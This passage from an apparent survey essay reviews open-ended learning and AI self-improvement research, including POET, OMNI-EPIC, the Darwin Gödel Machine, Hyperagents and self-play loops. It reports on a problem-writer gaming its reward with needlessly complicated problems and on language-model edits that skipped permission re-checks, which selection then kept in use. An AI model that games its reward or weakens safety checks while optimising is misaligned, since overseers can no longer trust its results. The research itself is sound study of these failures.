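The researchers had expected the fourth strategy to be the last and had not foreseen that a seeker could ride a box. Box riding therefore comes close to an unplanned capability, although it depends on a quirk of the simulator that lets agents push themselves along even when their feet are off the ground. In a variant of the game where the hiders had to protect food, the hiders used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. The researchers had hoped the hiders would build large forts around the food.

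No seventh strategy appeared in the main game. Baker and colleagues write that its space of strategies is inherently bounded and will probably not go beyond these six. Their other tests support this explanation, because simpler worlds produced fewer strategies. Four appeared when they removed the walls but kept everything else random, and two when they also limited each team to one agent.

The amount of training also mattered. The standard setup needed 34 hours and 132.3 million games, or 31.7 billion time steps, to reach the fourth strategy. When the researchers cut the experience in each training update to an eighth or a quarter of the standard amount, training never converged. A laboratory with a smaller budget might therefore have seen progress stop and blamed the game, when the cause was too little computation.

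The new abilities were also narrow. Baker and colleagues gave trained agents five other tasks in the same kind of world, and hide-and-seek training helped slightly with three. In one of the other two, which was to build a shelter around a cylinder, agents that had spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters learned slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch.

### Language models at Core War

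In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) started an arms race between programs written by a language model. The programs, called warriors, play Core War, a 1984 game in which they share one circular memory and try to make each other crash. A warrior can copy itself, search for enemies or scatter instructions that stop any program running them.

The method begins with one warrior and adds another in each round:

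1. The language model writes new warriors and edits existing ones.
2. Each candidate fights all the winners of earlier rounds at once.
3. An archive sorts candidates by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best of each type.
4. The best candidate overall joins the list of opponents, and nobody changes it again.

Step 4 guards against cycling, because a new warrior can't win just by beating the latest champion if it loses to earlier ones. To test this, the researchers counted trios of warriors in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. There were 77% fewer when warriors faced up to ten earlier champions than when they faced only the latest one.

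The researchers also used warriors written by people as outside opponents. They first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human ones, in a single round. Together, these specialists beat or tied 96.3% of the human warriors, but each one alone beat or tied only 27.9% on average. In the arms races, which started from 96 different human warriors, champions beat or tied a growing share of 317 human opponents over the rounds. This is good evidence of real progress, because the champions had not trained against most of these opponents.

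Champions from the 96 different races also had increasingly similar results against the human warriors, while their code remained as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. The trend was weak and showed up only when they combined many runs. Some of it may also come from measuring behaviour by a warrior's list of scores against the human opponents. Those scores have a maximum, so any two warriors that beat almost everyone will have similar lists, even if they win in different ways.

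Behaviour changed more slowly in later rounds. The researchers expected some slowing, because a new champion is half the opposition when there are two opponents but only a tenth when there are ten. Keeping past opponents prevents cycling but also makes each round more like the last. The rivals made the warriors more robust, but the experiment doesn't show that rivals would keep producing new kinds of strategy.

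The company Sakana AI, which carried out the work with MIT, presents it as a foundation for applying recursive self-improvement to cybersecurity. However, the warriors improved without any change to the language model that wrote them.

### POET: obstacle courses and walkers

A task generator doesn't need an opponent. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, paired each of a growing set of obstacle courses with a neural network that controls a two-legged walker. The walker scores points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. A course counts as solved if the walker reaches the end with at least 230 points. POET starts with flat ground and an untrained network, then repeats these steps:

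1. Pick courses on which the walker scores at least 200, and make altered copies with, for example, a wider gap or a higher stump.
2. Test a walker on each copy. Discard the copy if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy).
3. Add the copies that differ most from earlier courses. If there are too many courses, retire the oldest.
4. Train every walker on its own course.
5. From time to time, try each walker on the other courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, or does so after a little training, a copy of the visitor takes over.

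Step 5 matters because a skill learned in one environment can be useful in another. In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to shuffle on its knees. A copy moved to a course with small stumps, where it eventually had to stand up to get over them. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it replaced the kneeling one and improved further, reaching 349 points. The kneeling walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

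The researchers then trained new walkers directly on five of POET's courses without using POET, running the same learning algorithm five times on each course. The best score in the 25 attempts was 39.6. The walkers had reached the kind of dead end that novelty search was designed to escape. They had learned to stop in front of dangerous obstacles, which avoids the penalty for falling but makes it impossible to finish.

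Next, the researchers trained walkers on a series of courses that grew steadily more like the target. This often worked for the easiest of three difficulty levels but not for the two harder ones. POET solved no courses at the hardest level when the researchers switched off the transfers in step 5. These results suggest that progress depended on having many courses at once and moving walkers between them, not just on starting with easy ones.

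The comparison favours POET in two ways. The researchers chose the targets from courses that POET had already solved, whereas the other methods had to solve those same courses. They also gave the other methods only as much training as POET had used on the line of courses that led to each target, not counting its training on other branches. POET is therefore good at finding hard problems that it can solve, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't guarantee a solution to a problem chosen in advance.

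### A richer supply of courses

POET's first version could vary only a few kinds of obstacle, each up to a maximum size. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced these obstacles with terrain produced by small neural networks, which compute the height of the ground at each horizontal position. Because the networks can grow as they evolve, they can in theory produce any landscape.

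Enhanced POET also recognises new kinds of course without relying on a list of obstacles, by comparing how courses rank the walkers. A walker that holds one leg up, for instance, may come last on flat ground and first among high stumps. Suppose three walkers finish first, second and third on one course. Enhanced POET records these ranks as 0.5, 0 and −0.5. If another course reverses the order, the distance between the two courses is √(1<sup>2</sup> + 0<sup>2</sup> + 1<sup>2</sup>), or about 1.41. If it leaves the order unchanged, the distance is zero, however different the ground looks.

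To measure progress, the researchers counted the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for any walker produced so far and that POET later solved. They call this count the "accumulated number of novel environments created and solved" (ANNECS). In the original POET, it levelled off after about 20,000 rounds. In Enhanced POET, it rose slightly more slowly after round 30,000 but was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000 rounds, which took about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

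This comparison comes close to showing why a system levels off, since the old and new versions share the same basic algorithm. The researchers changed several things at once, but they also tested two of the changes separately. With the old obstacles, the new measure of novelty produced courses as varied and difficult as before but used 82% more computation. A stricter rule for transfers also gave the same results, with about 20% less computation. The richer supply of courses is therefore the most likely reason the plateau disappeared.

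It probably only postponed the plateau. Wang and colleagues expect the count to flatten eventually, because a walker with a fixed body can cross only a limited range of terrain. The count also measures solved courses rather than abilities, so it could keep rising while walkers learned slight variations of the same few gaits.

Researchers can also combine rivals with generated tasks. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, a method that trains a student on pairs of opponents and levels. It looks for pairs with high *regret*, an estimate of how far the student falls short of the best possible result. A level may be hard only against a certain opponent, so choosing the hardest opponent and the hardest level separately can miss the pair the student would learn the most from. The levels grew more complex during training, with more walls in a shooting game and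 sharper turns in a racing game.

### Why difficulty is not enough

A task generator needs a filter because an agent learns little from tasks that are much too hard or too easy for it. An arms race can disengage for the same reason. Suppose an agent passes or fails each attempt, and its chance of passing is 1%. It will fail all ten attempts in a batch about 90% of the time (0.99<sup>10</sup>), leaving no success to learn from. A task that it passes 99% of the time has the opposite problem, because it will usually pass all ten attempts. If its chance is 50%, all ten attempts have the same result only about 0.2% of the time.

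A task can have the right difficulty and still be pointless. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) give the example of an agent that keeps learning to arrange silverware in slightly new ways. They argue that formulas for what makes a task interesting tend to fail because agents find trivial ways to satisfy them. They instead use a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, since it was trained on a great deal of writing about what people find interesting or dull.

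OMNI first favours tasks on which the agent's success rate has recently changed. It then prompts a language model with a list of what the agent can already do and asks which other tasks would be interesting. Tasks the model labels boring become a thousand times less likely to come up in training.

The researchers tested this in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft. They mixed 15 useful tasks with 90 repetitive ones, such as collecting a certain number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. They also used BabyAI, a small grid world with 1,364 possible tasks. The table shows the median number of tasks that agents learned to complete at least 20% of the time, over ten runs:

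| How training tasks were chosen | Crafter, useful tasks | Crafter, all tasks | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| By recent change in success | 9 | 55 | 4 |
| By recent change and the model's judgement | 14 | 82 | 8 |

The filter clearly helped. Agents even learned more of the repetitive tasks, though they practised them less. But the researchers chose in advance which Crafter tasks counted as boring, and most of these were obvious repeats. The experiment shows that a language model can recognise repetition, which is much easier than recognising the first step towards an important new ability. The experiment also couldn't continue for long, since the agents had learned 14 of the 15 useful tasks.

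### Tasks written as code

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed the fixed list of tasks. A language model reads a sample of solved and failed tasks from an archive and describes a new one in words. A model then writes the code for it, including the simulated world, the reward and a test of success. A second check compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly new. An agent trains on each remaining task, starting from the network that solved the most similar earlier task.

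The system based new tasks on earlier ones. A simulated robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The system then proposed a bridge with both, which the robot also learned to cross. When the robot failed on an obstacle course, the next version had fewer obstacles. In one of five runs with training, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the system rejected one more as uninteresting.

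The researchers measured progress with the ANNECS count, but also required a language model to find each task interesting. The count rose for as long as they could continue the runs. They call this "a new high watermark" for the field, but the evidence is weaker than for Enhanced POET. The runs with training were short, and when 50 people checked whether the robot had completed its tasks, they agreed with the automatic test only 72.7% of the time. The count also relies on the same kind of judgement that was used to choose the tasks, so it would miss any fault common to both judgements.

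Another result avoids this circularity. In three longer runs, the researchers skipped the training and assumed that the robot could solve every task. They measured how widely the tasks spread across a map of their descriptions and code. The tasks covered significantly more of the map than they did without either the archive or the judgement of interest. This shows that the filter made the tasks more varied, but not that a robot could have learned them.

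### Searching for lifelike patterns

Researchers have also used learned judges to search for artificial life simulations with interesting behaviour. Some of the *Digital Red Queen* researchers helped to introduce one such system, ASAL (Automated Search for Artificial Life), in 2024. It feeds snapshots of a simulation to a model trained on images, which turns each snapshot into a list of numbers. ASAL can then look for simulations that match a written description, for a varied collection of simulations, or for a single simulation that keeps producing snapshots unlike any of its earlier ones.

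The last kind of search selects simulations because they stay novel until the end of the test, so their novelty over that period is not independent evidence of open-endedness. Someone would have to run them much longer to see whether the novelty lasts. The judge also works only from pictures, so it could miss a new ability that barely changes the picture or reward a new pattern that involves no new ability.

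In *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking*, Lorantos and Spector (2025) scored patterns using a model that learned from the simulation's own patterns instead of from human data. Lenia is a smooth version of the grid simulation Game of Life, and its patterns can move and hold themselves together much as living things do. The search had no outside goal and favoured patterns that were stable, far from the average, and in a region with few others. A pattern's rank depended on how many patterns in the archive were at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one.

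Lorantos and Spector compared this with rewarding stability alone, in 50 runs of 2,500 generations for each method. Variety was 0.91% higher with the three goals, and complexity was 1.06% lower. These differences are too small to matter much, though they are too consistent to be chance. One reason may be that both methods used an archive that already preserved variety. The researchers report only the final populations and leave tests such as evolutionary activity and MODES for later, so their results can't show whether novelty was still appearing.

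### Does a learned judge only move the ceiling?

A sceptic could say that a language model's judgements of what is interesting come from human writing, so a search that depends on them might stop when it has used up the ideas people already have, or when it reaches ideas too strange for the model to recognise as interesting. The model would then be another fixed part of the environment, like POET's list of obstacles but larger.

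So far, no experiment has tested this directly, because other limits came first:

| System | Was novelty continuing at the end? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek | No, after six strategies | The game's objects and rules |
| Digital Red Queen | Yes, but more slowly | Each new rival changed the challenge less |
| Original POET | No, after about 20,000 rounds | The list of obstacles |
| Enhanced POET | Yes | Budget, and eventually the walker's body |
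| OMNI in Crafter | Hardly, with 14 of 15 useful tasks learned | The list of tasks |
| OMNI-EPIC | Yes | Budget, and eventually the physics simulator |
| ASAL | Yes, but the search selected for it | The length of the test and a judge that sees only pictures |
| Lenia with three goals | Not measured | Unknown |

Faldor and colleagues partly answer the sceptic. Their judge compares each task with a growing archive, so its standard changes as the system makes discoveries. They suggest this could take the system well beyond human data, but leave the question open. They also propose letting the system write its own simulators, which would remove the limit it would probably reach first.

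A judge can mistakenly accept trivial variations or reject a task that would have led to something important. People can notice the first mistake by reading the archive, but the second goes unnoticed because no agent ever trains on the rejected task. Researchers could measure the second kind by training agents on a random sample of rejected tasks and checking whether training on any of those tasks makes later ones easier. If useful tasks became more common among the rejects as a run went on, the judge would increasingly be limiting what agents could learn.

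A judge that doesn't rely on human ideas can have the same weakness. Enhanced POET recognises a new kind of course by how it changes the ranking of existing walkers. If a course needs a skill that none of them has, they all do equally badly, so the ranking contains no information. The difficulty filter would discard the course anyway.

As the sceptic argues, each of these remedies probably raises the limit without removing it. For someone forecasting a particular run, however, how far the limit rises matters more. Enhanced POET kept solving new courses for at least three times as many rounds as the original, and it still had new courses to solve when the researchers ran out of computation.

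## Whether AI self-improvement loops level off

Arms races and task generators can produce better agents without changing the process that produces them. In a self-improvement loop, that process changes too, so gains could in principle build on one another. Current loops change different things:

- *Answers*: a model drafts a solution, criticises it and rewrites it. Nothing carries over to the next problem.
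- *Training data and weights*: a model writes problems, attempts them and trains on the results.
- *Agent code*: the model stays fixed while the agent rewrites its own tools, prompts and workflow.
- *The improvement procedure*: the agent also rewrites the code that decides what to change next.

Ren and colleagues describe changes to a model's weights as slower but more stable, and changes to the surrounding code as faster and easier to reverse.

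Loops also need a way to judge each change. Software tests and proof checkers give definite results, though they can miss whatever nobody thought to test. Some loops instead accept the answer a model gives most often, which can reward a mistake the model makes consistently. Others rely on a second model's evaluation, which may also be wrong.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. For realistic systems, nobody can produce such proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with an experiment: make the change, then see how the new agent does on a coding benchmark. They started with one simple agent that ran on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had a tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. The system then repeated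 these steps until it had made 80 new agents:

1. Pick a parent from the archive.
2. Show another model, OpenAI's o1, the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and ask for one general improvement.
3. Have the parent make that improvement to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. Test the new agent on 10 tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

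Step 1 favours agents that score well and have few offspring. If an agent solves a share α of its tasks and has n working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e<sup>−10(α − 0.5)</sup>) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves half its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, while one that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.12 × 1 = 0.12. The weaker agent is therefore slightly more likely to become the next parent, so the archive keeps weaker agents in use as possible stepping stones to better ones.

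On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks, compared with 20% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The Polyglot scores in this table come from a subset of 50 tasks:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot subset |
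|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, the agents made almost no progress, because one bad edit handicapped every later one. Using only the best agent as a parent also lowered the SWE-bench score by about 10 points. Two agents in the best agent's lineage scored lower than their parents, much as the EQU lineage in Avida passed through harmful mutations.

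Self-editing also mattered. When the original agent made every edit, scores rose early and then tapered off. About 51% of the full system's new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in the versions without self-editing or without the archive. This suggests the agents were getting better at both changing themselves and doing the benchmark tasks.

The SWE-bench result comes from one run, which took two weeks and cost about $22,000. The version without self-editing and the version without an archive each cost about $10,000, so the full system also had more than twice the budget. Three runs on Polyglot gave similar scores, so luck is less likely to explain that result.

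Most of the changes were sensible engineering. The agent learned to view selected lines, replace short pieces of text instead of whole files, and make several attempts and have a model choose the best one. These changes helped other models too. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, while the starting agent solved 19%. But the agent that evolved on Polyglot, where OpenAI's o3-mini did the test tasks, scored little more than one point above the starting agent when either of two Claude models replaced o3-mini. Some of its improvements may have compensated for weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

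Step 2 could also have leaked answers, because o1 saw the benchmark's private tests. Zhang and colleagues inspected the agents' changes and found no memorised solutions. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, so memorisation can't explain most of the gain.

It is unclear whether a longer run would have continued to improve. The underlying model was frozen, so the loop could only make better use of the model's existing abilities. The benchmark score also cannot rise above 100%.

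### Rewriting the part that makes improvements

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change how o1 proposed improvements. It also relied on the fact that getting better at coding tasks helps an agent edit its own code. Getting better at writing poetry would not help an agent do this. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues combined the part that performs tasks and the part that makes changes into one program that could edit both.

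This made little difference to coding. Over 80 rounds, the score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the earlier system's. The researchers then tried predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and writing reward functions to train a simulated robot. The table shows median test scores from five runs of 100 rounds, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
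|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| The same, adapted to each task by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |

The scores for paper decisions exaggerate the improvement. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. If accepted and rejected papers were equally common, random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5. Much of the rise to 0.710 may therefore come from learning to format answers correctly. The differences between hyperagents and the hand-adapted system could also be due to chance. The main result is that the program did this adaptation itself.

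Another experiment tested whether the system had become better at making improvements. The researchers took programs that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots, froze the part that makes changes (the improver), and gave it 50 attempts to produce an agent that could grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The median gain was 0 with the original improver and 0.630 with the evolved one. Moving only the evolved improver to the new task gave 0.620, and moving only the evolved task-solver gave 0.100. The skill of making improvements had transferred, although these agents also started with a score of zero because of the answer format.

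The evolved improver had built itself a log of past scores and a memory of the effects of earlier changes. It noted, for example, that one change had made the paper reviewer accept far too many papers. No reward specified these tools, so they come close to unplanned capabilities, though few software engineers would find them surprising.

The transferred skill gave the system a head start but did not clearly raise its final level. After 200 rounds on mathematics grading, the programs with earlier experience scored 0.640 and those without it scored 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. Starting from an evolved improver and a strong human-written grader, the system reached 0.700, compared with 0.670 for the human-written grader alone.

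A loop can keep improving its own procedure and still level off. Suppose the first rewrite raises the improver's performance by 50% of its original level, the next by 25% of that level, the next by 12.5%, and so on. Every rewrite helps, but the improver never becomes twice as good as it was at the start. Researchers would need to measure several successive rewrites, giving each the same resources, to tell this pattern from acceleration.

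In the September survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu and colleagues similarly distinguish repeated optimisation from recursive improvement. They consider whether a system gets better at its tasks, keeps its old capabilities and improves the procedure that produces further updates. Hyperagents provide evidence of an improved procedure in one transfer experiment. Wu and colleagues find no study that establishes unrestricted improvement, and name the quality of feedback, interactions between updates and independent validation as the main constraints.

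### Sharing discoveries between agents

Discoveries can go unused even in a large archive of agents. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each agent has one parent, so a useful tool in one branch does not reach the others unless they invent it again. *Group-Evolving Agents* describes a system that chooses parents in pairs and gives each parent the records of both. The system ranks possible parents by their score multiplied by the square root of their novelty, which measures how much an agent's pattern of solved and unsolved tasks differs from those of its most similar neighbours.

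With about the same number of agents, sharing raised the final score on SWE-bench Verified from 56.7% to 71.0%, and on Polyglot from 68.3% to 88.3%. The researchers identified nine tools that had driven improvement. The best agent in the sharing system had eight of them, while the best agent in the branching system had five. The branching system had also discovered the other four, but they remained in separate branches.

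This is fairly direct evidence that some loops stall because they fail to combine their discoveries, even when they are still making new ones. POET's transfers between obstacle courses addressed a similar problem. The sharing system also repaired a planted bug in 1.4 rounds on average, compared with 5 for an agent working alone, because the faulty agent could consult one without the bug.

The curves rose sharply in the middle and later stages, but this is poor evidence of acceleration. The researchers replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 two-thirds of the way through the SWE-bench runs and halfway through the Polyglot runs. Both systems switched at the same stage, so the comparison between them is fair, but some of the late rise came from the stronger model, which neither system had created. The human-designed agents in the comparison also used a different model.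 One of them, built on GPT-5, scored 71.8% on SWE-bench Verified, about the same as the sharing system.

### When a model writes its own lessons

Self-play changes the model itself, so it could escape the limit that a frozen model imposes. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), Absolute Zero has a model write programming tasks and runs code to check the solutions. R-Zero works on mathematics without an outside check:

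1. A questioner writes a problem.
2. A solver answers it several times, and the system treats the most common answer as correct.
3. The questioner's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, minus a penalty for repetition.
4. The solver trains on problems of medium difficulty and earns a reward for giving the most common answer.

The questioner's reward is 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8 before the penalty if six of ten answers agree, and zero if all ten agree. But if the six matching answers are wrong, the solver learns to give that answer more often.

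Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran six self-training methods, including Absolute Zero and R-Zero, for 15 rounds on a model with 4 billion parameters. All six improved, levelled off and then got worse. The researchers followed the basic loop most closely, sampling eight solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems that the model had not trained on:

| Round | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in eight | Different correct methods per problem |
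|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

The same pattern appeared with a different model with 8 billion parameters and in a code generation test. It is worse than a plateau in the digital evolution sense, because the model lost abilities it had already gained. A developer can avoid the loss by saving each version and going back to the best one, but the plateau would remain.

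Wang and colleagues argue that the loops stop learning because their training data stop containing anything new. To measure this, they train a small language model on the previous round's questions and answers. They then calculate how well it predicts the new round:

C<sub>t</sub> = (average prediction error on round t) − (average prediction error on round t − 1)

If the small model's error is 2.0 on the old data and 2.3 on the new, then C<sub>t</sub> is 0.3. If both errors are 2.0, C<sub>t</sub> is zero, and the new round adds little that the old one lacked. In the basic loop, C<sub>t</sub> reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Across the six methods, it fell below a warning threshold one to four rounds before the peak. Stopping after two consecutive low readings raised average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%.

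The measure is useful as an early warning, but it does not identify useful novelty. If a questioner began to write gibberish, its data would be hard to predict and C<sub>t</sub> would rise. Random strings pose a similar problem for definitions of open-endedness.

The researchers also tried to restart progress by adding outside examples that resembled the model's failures. The average mathematics score of their improved method rose from 53.6% to 55.7%, so a shortage of useful information was at least part of the cause of the plateau. A larger version of this test could separate the causes of plateaus in digital evolution by supplying one missing ingredient and checking whether growth resumes.

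### Why generated problems stop helping

Other teams blame the way models generate or select problems. *R-Diverse* (2026) identifies two ways problems can look more varied than they are. A system may avoid repetition within each batch but return to the same kinds of problem in later rounds, as rivals in an arms race can return to earlier strategies. It may also count two problems as different because they are worded differently, even though they require the same reasoning.

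*Survive or Collapse* (2026) separates the effects of the rule that decides which problems enter the training data from those of the reward for solving them. A strict entry rule kept training stable with every reward the researchers tried, including one based only on the model's agreement with itself. Without the entry rule, none of the rewards prevented collapse. When the solver was rewarded only for agreeing with itself, giving the questioner access to correct answers sped up the collapse, because the questioner then supplied clean problems on which the solver could most easily settle into a consistent but false pattern. These results show how to prevent collapse, but a stable system may still have stopped improving.

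*J-Zero* (2026) notes that a fixed judge may also limit how far a system can improve, so it trains the judge along with the questioner and the solver. This could raise the limit, but a judge that learns from the same loop might come to share the solver's mistakes.

Many recent systems bring in outside information. *Learning What to Practice* describes loops that take questions from documents, use labelled examples or give the model tools. Another system makes better use of information already inside the loop by storing the recurring causes of a solver's errors and writing new problems about them.

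### Progress with a reliable checker

Lean is a programming language for mathematics whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. Unlike R-Zero's solver, a model that trains on proofs in Lean can't be rewarded for a wrong answer just because that answer is common. Even so, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that self-play for theorem proving tends to plateau.

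Bailey and colleagues argue that over long runs the problem-writer learns to exploit its reward by producing artificially complicated problems that don't help the solver. Lean can check a proof but not whether the problem is worth proving. They therefore had the same model act as a guide, which scores each problem on how clean and natural it is and how relevant it is to target problems the solver has not yet solved.

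With the guide, the system passed the projected ceiling of the strongest ordinary reinforcement learning method in fewer than 80 rounds. After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model given four attempts at each. This is good evidence that an earlier plateau came from the choice of training problems, not from a limit on what a small model could learn.

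The result is limited because Bailey and colleagues tracked the cumulative number of problems solved, which can't fall even if the solver loses the ability to solve some of them. This measure would have missed the kind of decline Wang and colleagues found. The small model also had 200 rounds of practice directed at a set of targets, so its success does not mean it was better at mathematics in general.

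Evolutionary program search can also use exact scores. In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, one agent edits a program for solving optimisation problems, such as finding the lowest point of a complicated mathematical surface. A second agent edits the first agent's instructions and its own. Within 100 steps, the system went from a naive design to programs that outperformed the best human-designed ones on three kinds of problem.

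Its score is the fraction of the distance from the starting value to the known optimum that a program covers. If the optimum is 0, a program that starts at 100 and reaches 10 scores (100 − 10)/(100 − 0) = 0.9. An exact score makes small improvements easy to recognise, but this one can't exceed 1, so the measured improvement must eventually end. The agents might still discover faster or simpler methods after that if the researchers also measured speed or simplicity. Proof search has more room for improvement, since mathematicians can always state harder theorems. With a reliable checker, a loop can keep improving without counting false proofs as progress, as long as something else supplies problems that the solver can learn from.

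### Does reinforcement learning create abilities or sharpen them?

A rising score can mean that a model has learned to do something new or that it now chooses good answers more consistently. Sceptics of reinforcement learning argue that it mostly improves consistency. Training can reward a correct solution only after the model produces it, so it can't directly reinforce a solution the model never produces.

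The number of attempts therefore affects whether an ability looks new. Suppose a model solves a problem 2% of the time. With 100 attempts, it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>). If training raises its success rate to 90% per attempt, a test with one attempt shows a large gain, but a test with 100 attempts shows a much smaller one because the model could usually find a solution before training.

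The later rounds of Wang and colleagues' experiment support the sceptics, and even suggest that training can narrow what a model can do. The researchers compare this stage to training a model to imitate its own most confident answers. By round 15, the model found only about half as many correct methods per problem as it had at its peak, and it solved far fewer problems even with eight attempts. But between rounds 2 and 4, the share of problems it solved in one attempt rose by 1.4 percentage points, and the share it solved within eight attempts rose by 1.6. The model can't have made these small gains just by becoming more consistent on problems it already solved within eight attempts, although the same abilities might have shown up earlier if it had been given 100 attempts.

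The argument that self-improvement loops can avoid leveling off depends on stepping stones, which are easier problems that prepare a model for harder ones. If a model has a one in a million chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, 100 attempts will almost certainly fail. But practice on easier theorems may raise the chance to 1%, which gives training some successes to reinforce. Avida populations never evolved EQU when it was the only rewarded function, but often did when simpler functions also earned rewards. Bailey and colleagues' results fit this account, because with well-chosen intermediate problems the solver passed the projected plateau of ordinary reinforcement learning.

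Both sides can therefore be right about different training runs. Repeating a fixed set of problems may mainly sharpen what a model can already do, while a good sequence of problems can bring new solutions within reach. The difference also matters less for some forecasts than the dispute suggests. If a capability is something a system can *reliably* do, a model whose success rate rises from 2% to 90% has gained one, even if some of its earlier attempts already contained the solution. A forecaster who wants advance warning can look for these early successes by sampling many answers before training begins.

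### Unwanted behaviour that survives selection

An archive can preserve faults as well as useful stepping stones. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied programs that must check whether a user has permission before they act. Language models repeatedly edited these programs, usually to make them cheaper to run.

One edit saved time by storing the result of a user's permission check and checking again only when the user's access token changed. The edited program passed every initial test. The researchers then added a rule that let someone else withdraw the permission without changing the token. The original program remained correct because it checked permission at every request, but the optimised program kept acting after permission had been withdrawn.

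In 22 of 48 histories, selection by old scores kept an unsafe program in use until the experiment ended, although every affected archive contained a correct alternative. All 22 came from programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol and none from those edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The experiment chose parents and updated the archive with the Darwin Gödel Machine's own functions, rather than a selection rule invented for the test. In a matched comparison, updating the old scores made all 48 final programs correct on the main tests, but three still behaved unsafely in separate tests.

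A related experiment with 72 histories tested which programs need checking again after the rules change:

| Programs checked under the new rule | Unsafe programs in use at the end | Fully correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 of 72 | 32 of 72 |
| Only the one to edit next | 22 of 72 | 32 of 72 |
| Only the one in use | 0 of 72 | 72 of 72 |
| Both | 0 of 72 | 72 of 72 |

In Avida, a trait that stops being useful also stops helping its carriers reproduce. But in an archive of scored programs, an old score may continue to favour a program after the conditions in which it was scored have changed. Selection can then keep a shortcut that has become harmful, because it used to be harmless and still appears efficient.

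Some faults survived even when the system detected them. Many systems keep the current program if no proposed replacement passes the tests. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 42 failed programs to repair. In 14 cases, six for GPT and eight for Sonnet, every proposed repair failed. Keeping the current program left all 14 unsafe, while restoring the correct original made them safe.

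Starting repairs from the original program also helped, although how much depended on which model did the editing. With full checks of the programs in use, the final programs in the main study were all correct and still cost over 43% less to run than the original, excluding the cost of the checks.

These were small programs with clear rules about permission, so the percentages are not estimates of how often larger agents will retain unsafe behaviour. The faults were also failures of an existing ability rather than unplanned capabilities, but the same selection rules could preserve an unplanned capability that nobody had tested for, especially if it came with a high score.

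### What laboratory figures measure

A laboratory can speed up its research with AI without running a closed self-improvement loop. Anthropic claimed that Claude had written 80% of the code merged into the company's software. That figure doesn't measure who chose the research questions, designed the experiments or decided which results to trust.

Even when AI writes a large share of the code, research may speed up only moderately. If researchers spend 40% of their time writing code and AI removes 80% of that work, the same research takes 60% + 8% = 68% of the original time, so it goes about 1.5 times as fast. If AI removed all the coding, the research would go only about 1.7 times as fast. AI help with other stages would raise these figures, while time spent checking AI-written code would lower them.

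METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising twice as fast as before is more relevant, because it is based on the models that the research produced. But people, computing power and AI assistance all contributed to those models. To isolate the contribution of AI assistance, a laboratory could give two research teams comparable staff, equal time and equal computing power but different generations of AI assistant, and compare how much each team improved the next model. Repeating this over several generations would show whether the benefit was growing or shrinking.

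## Whether new abilities are unpredictable in principle

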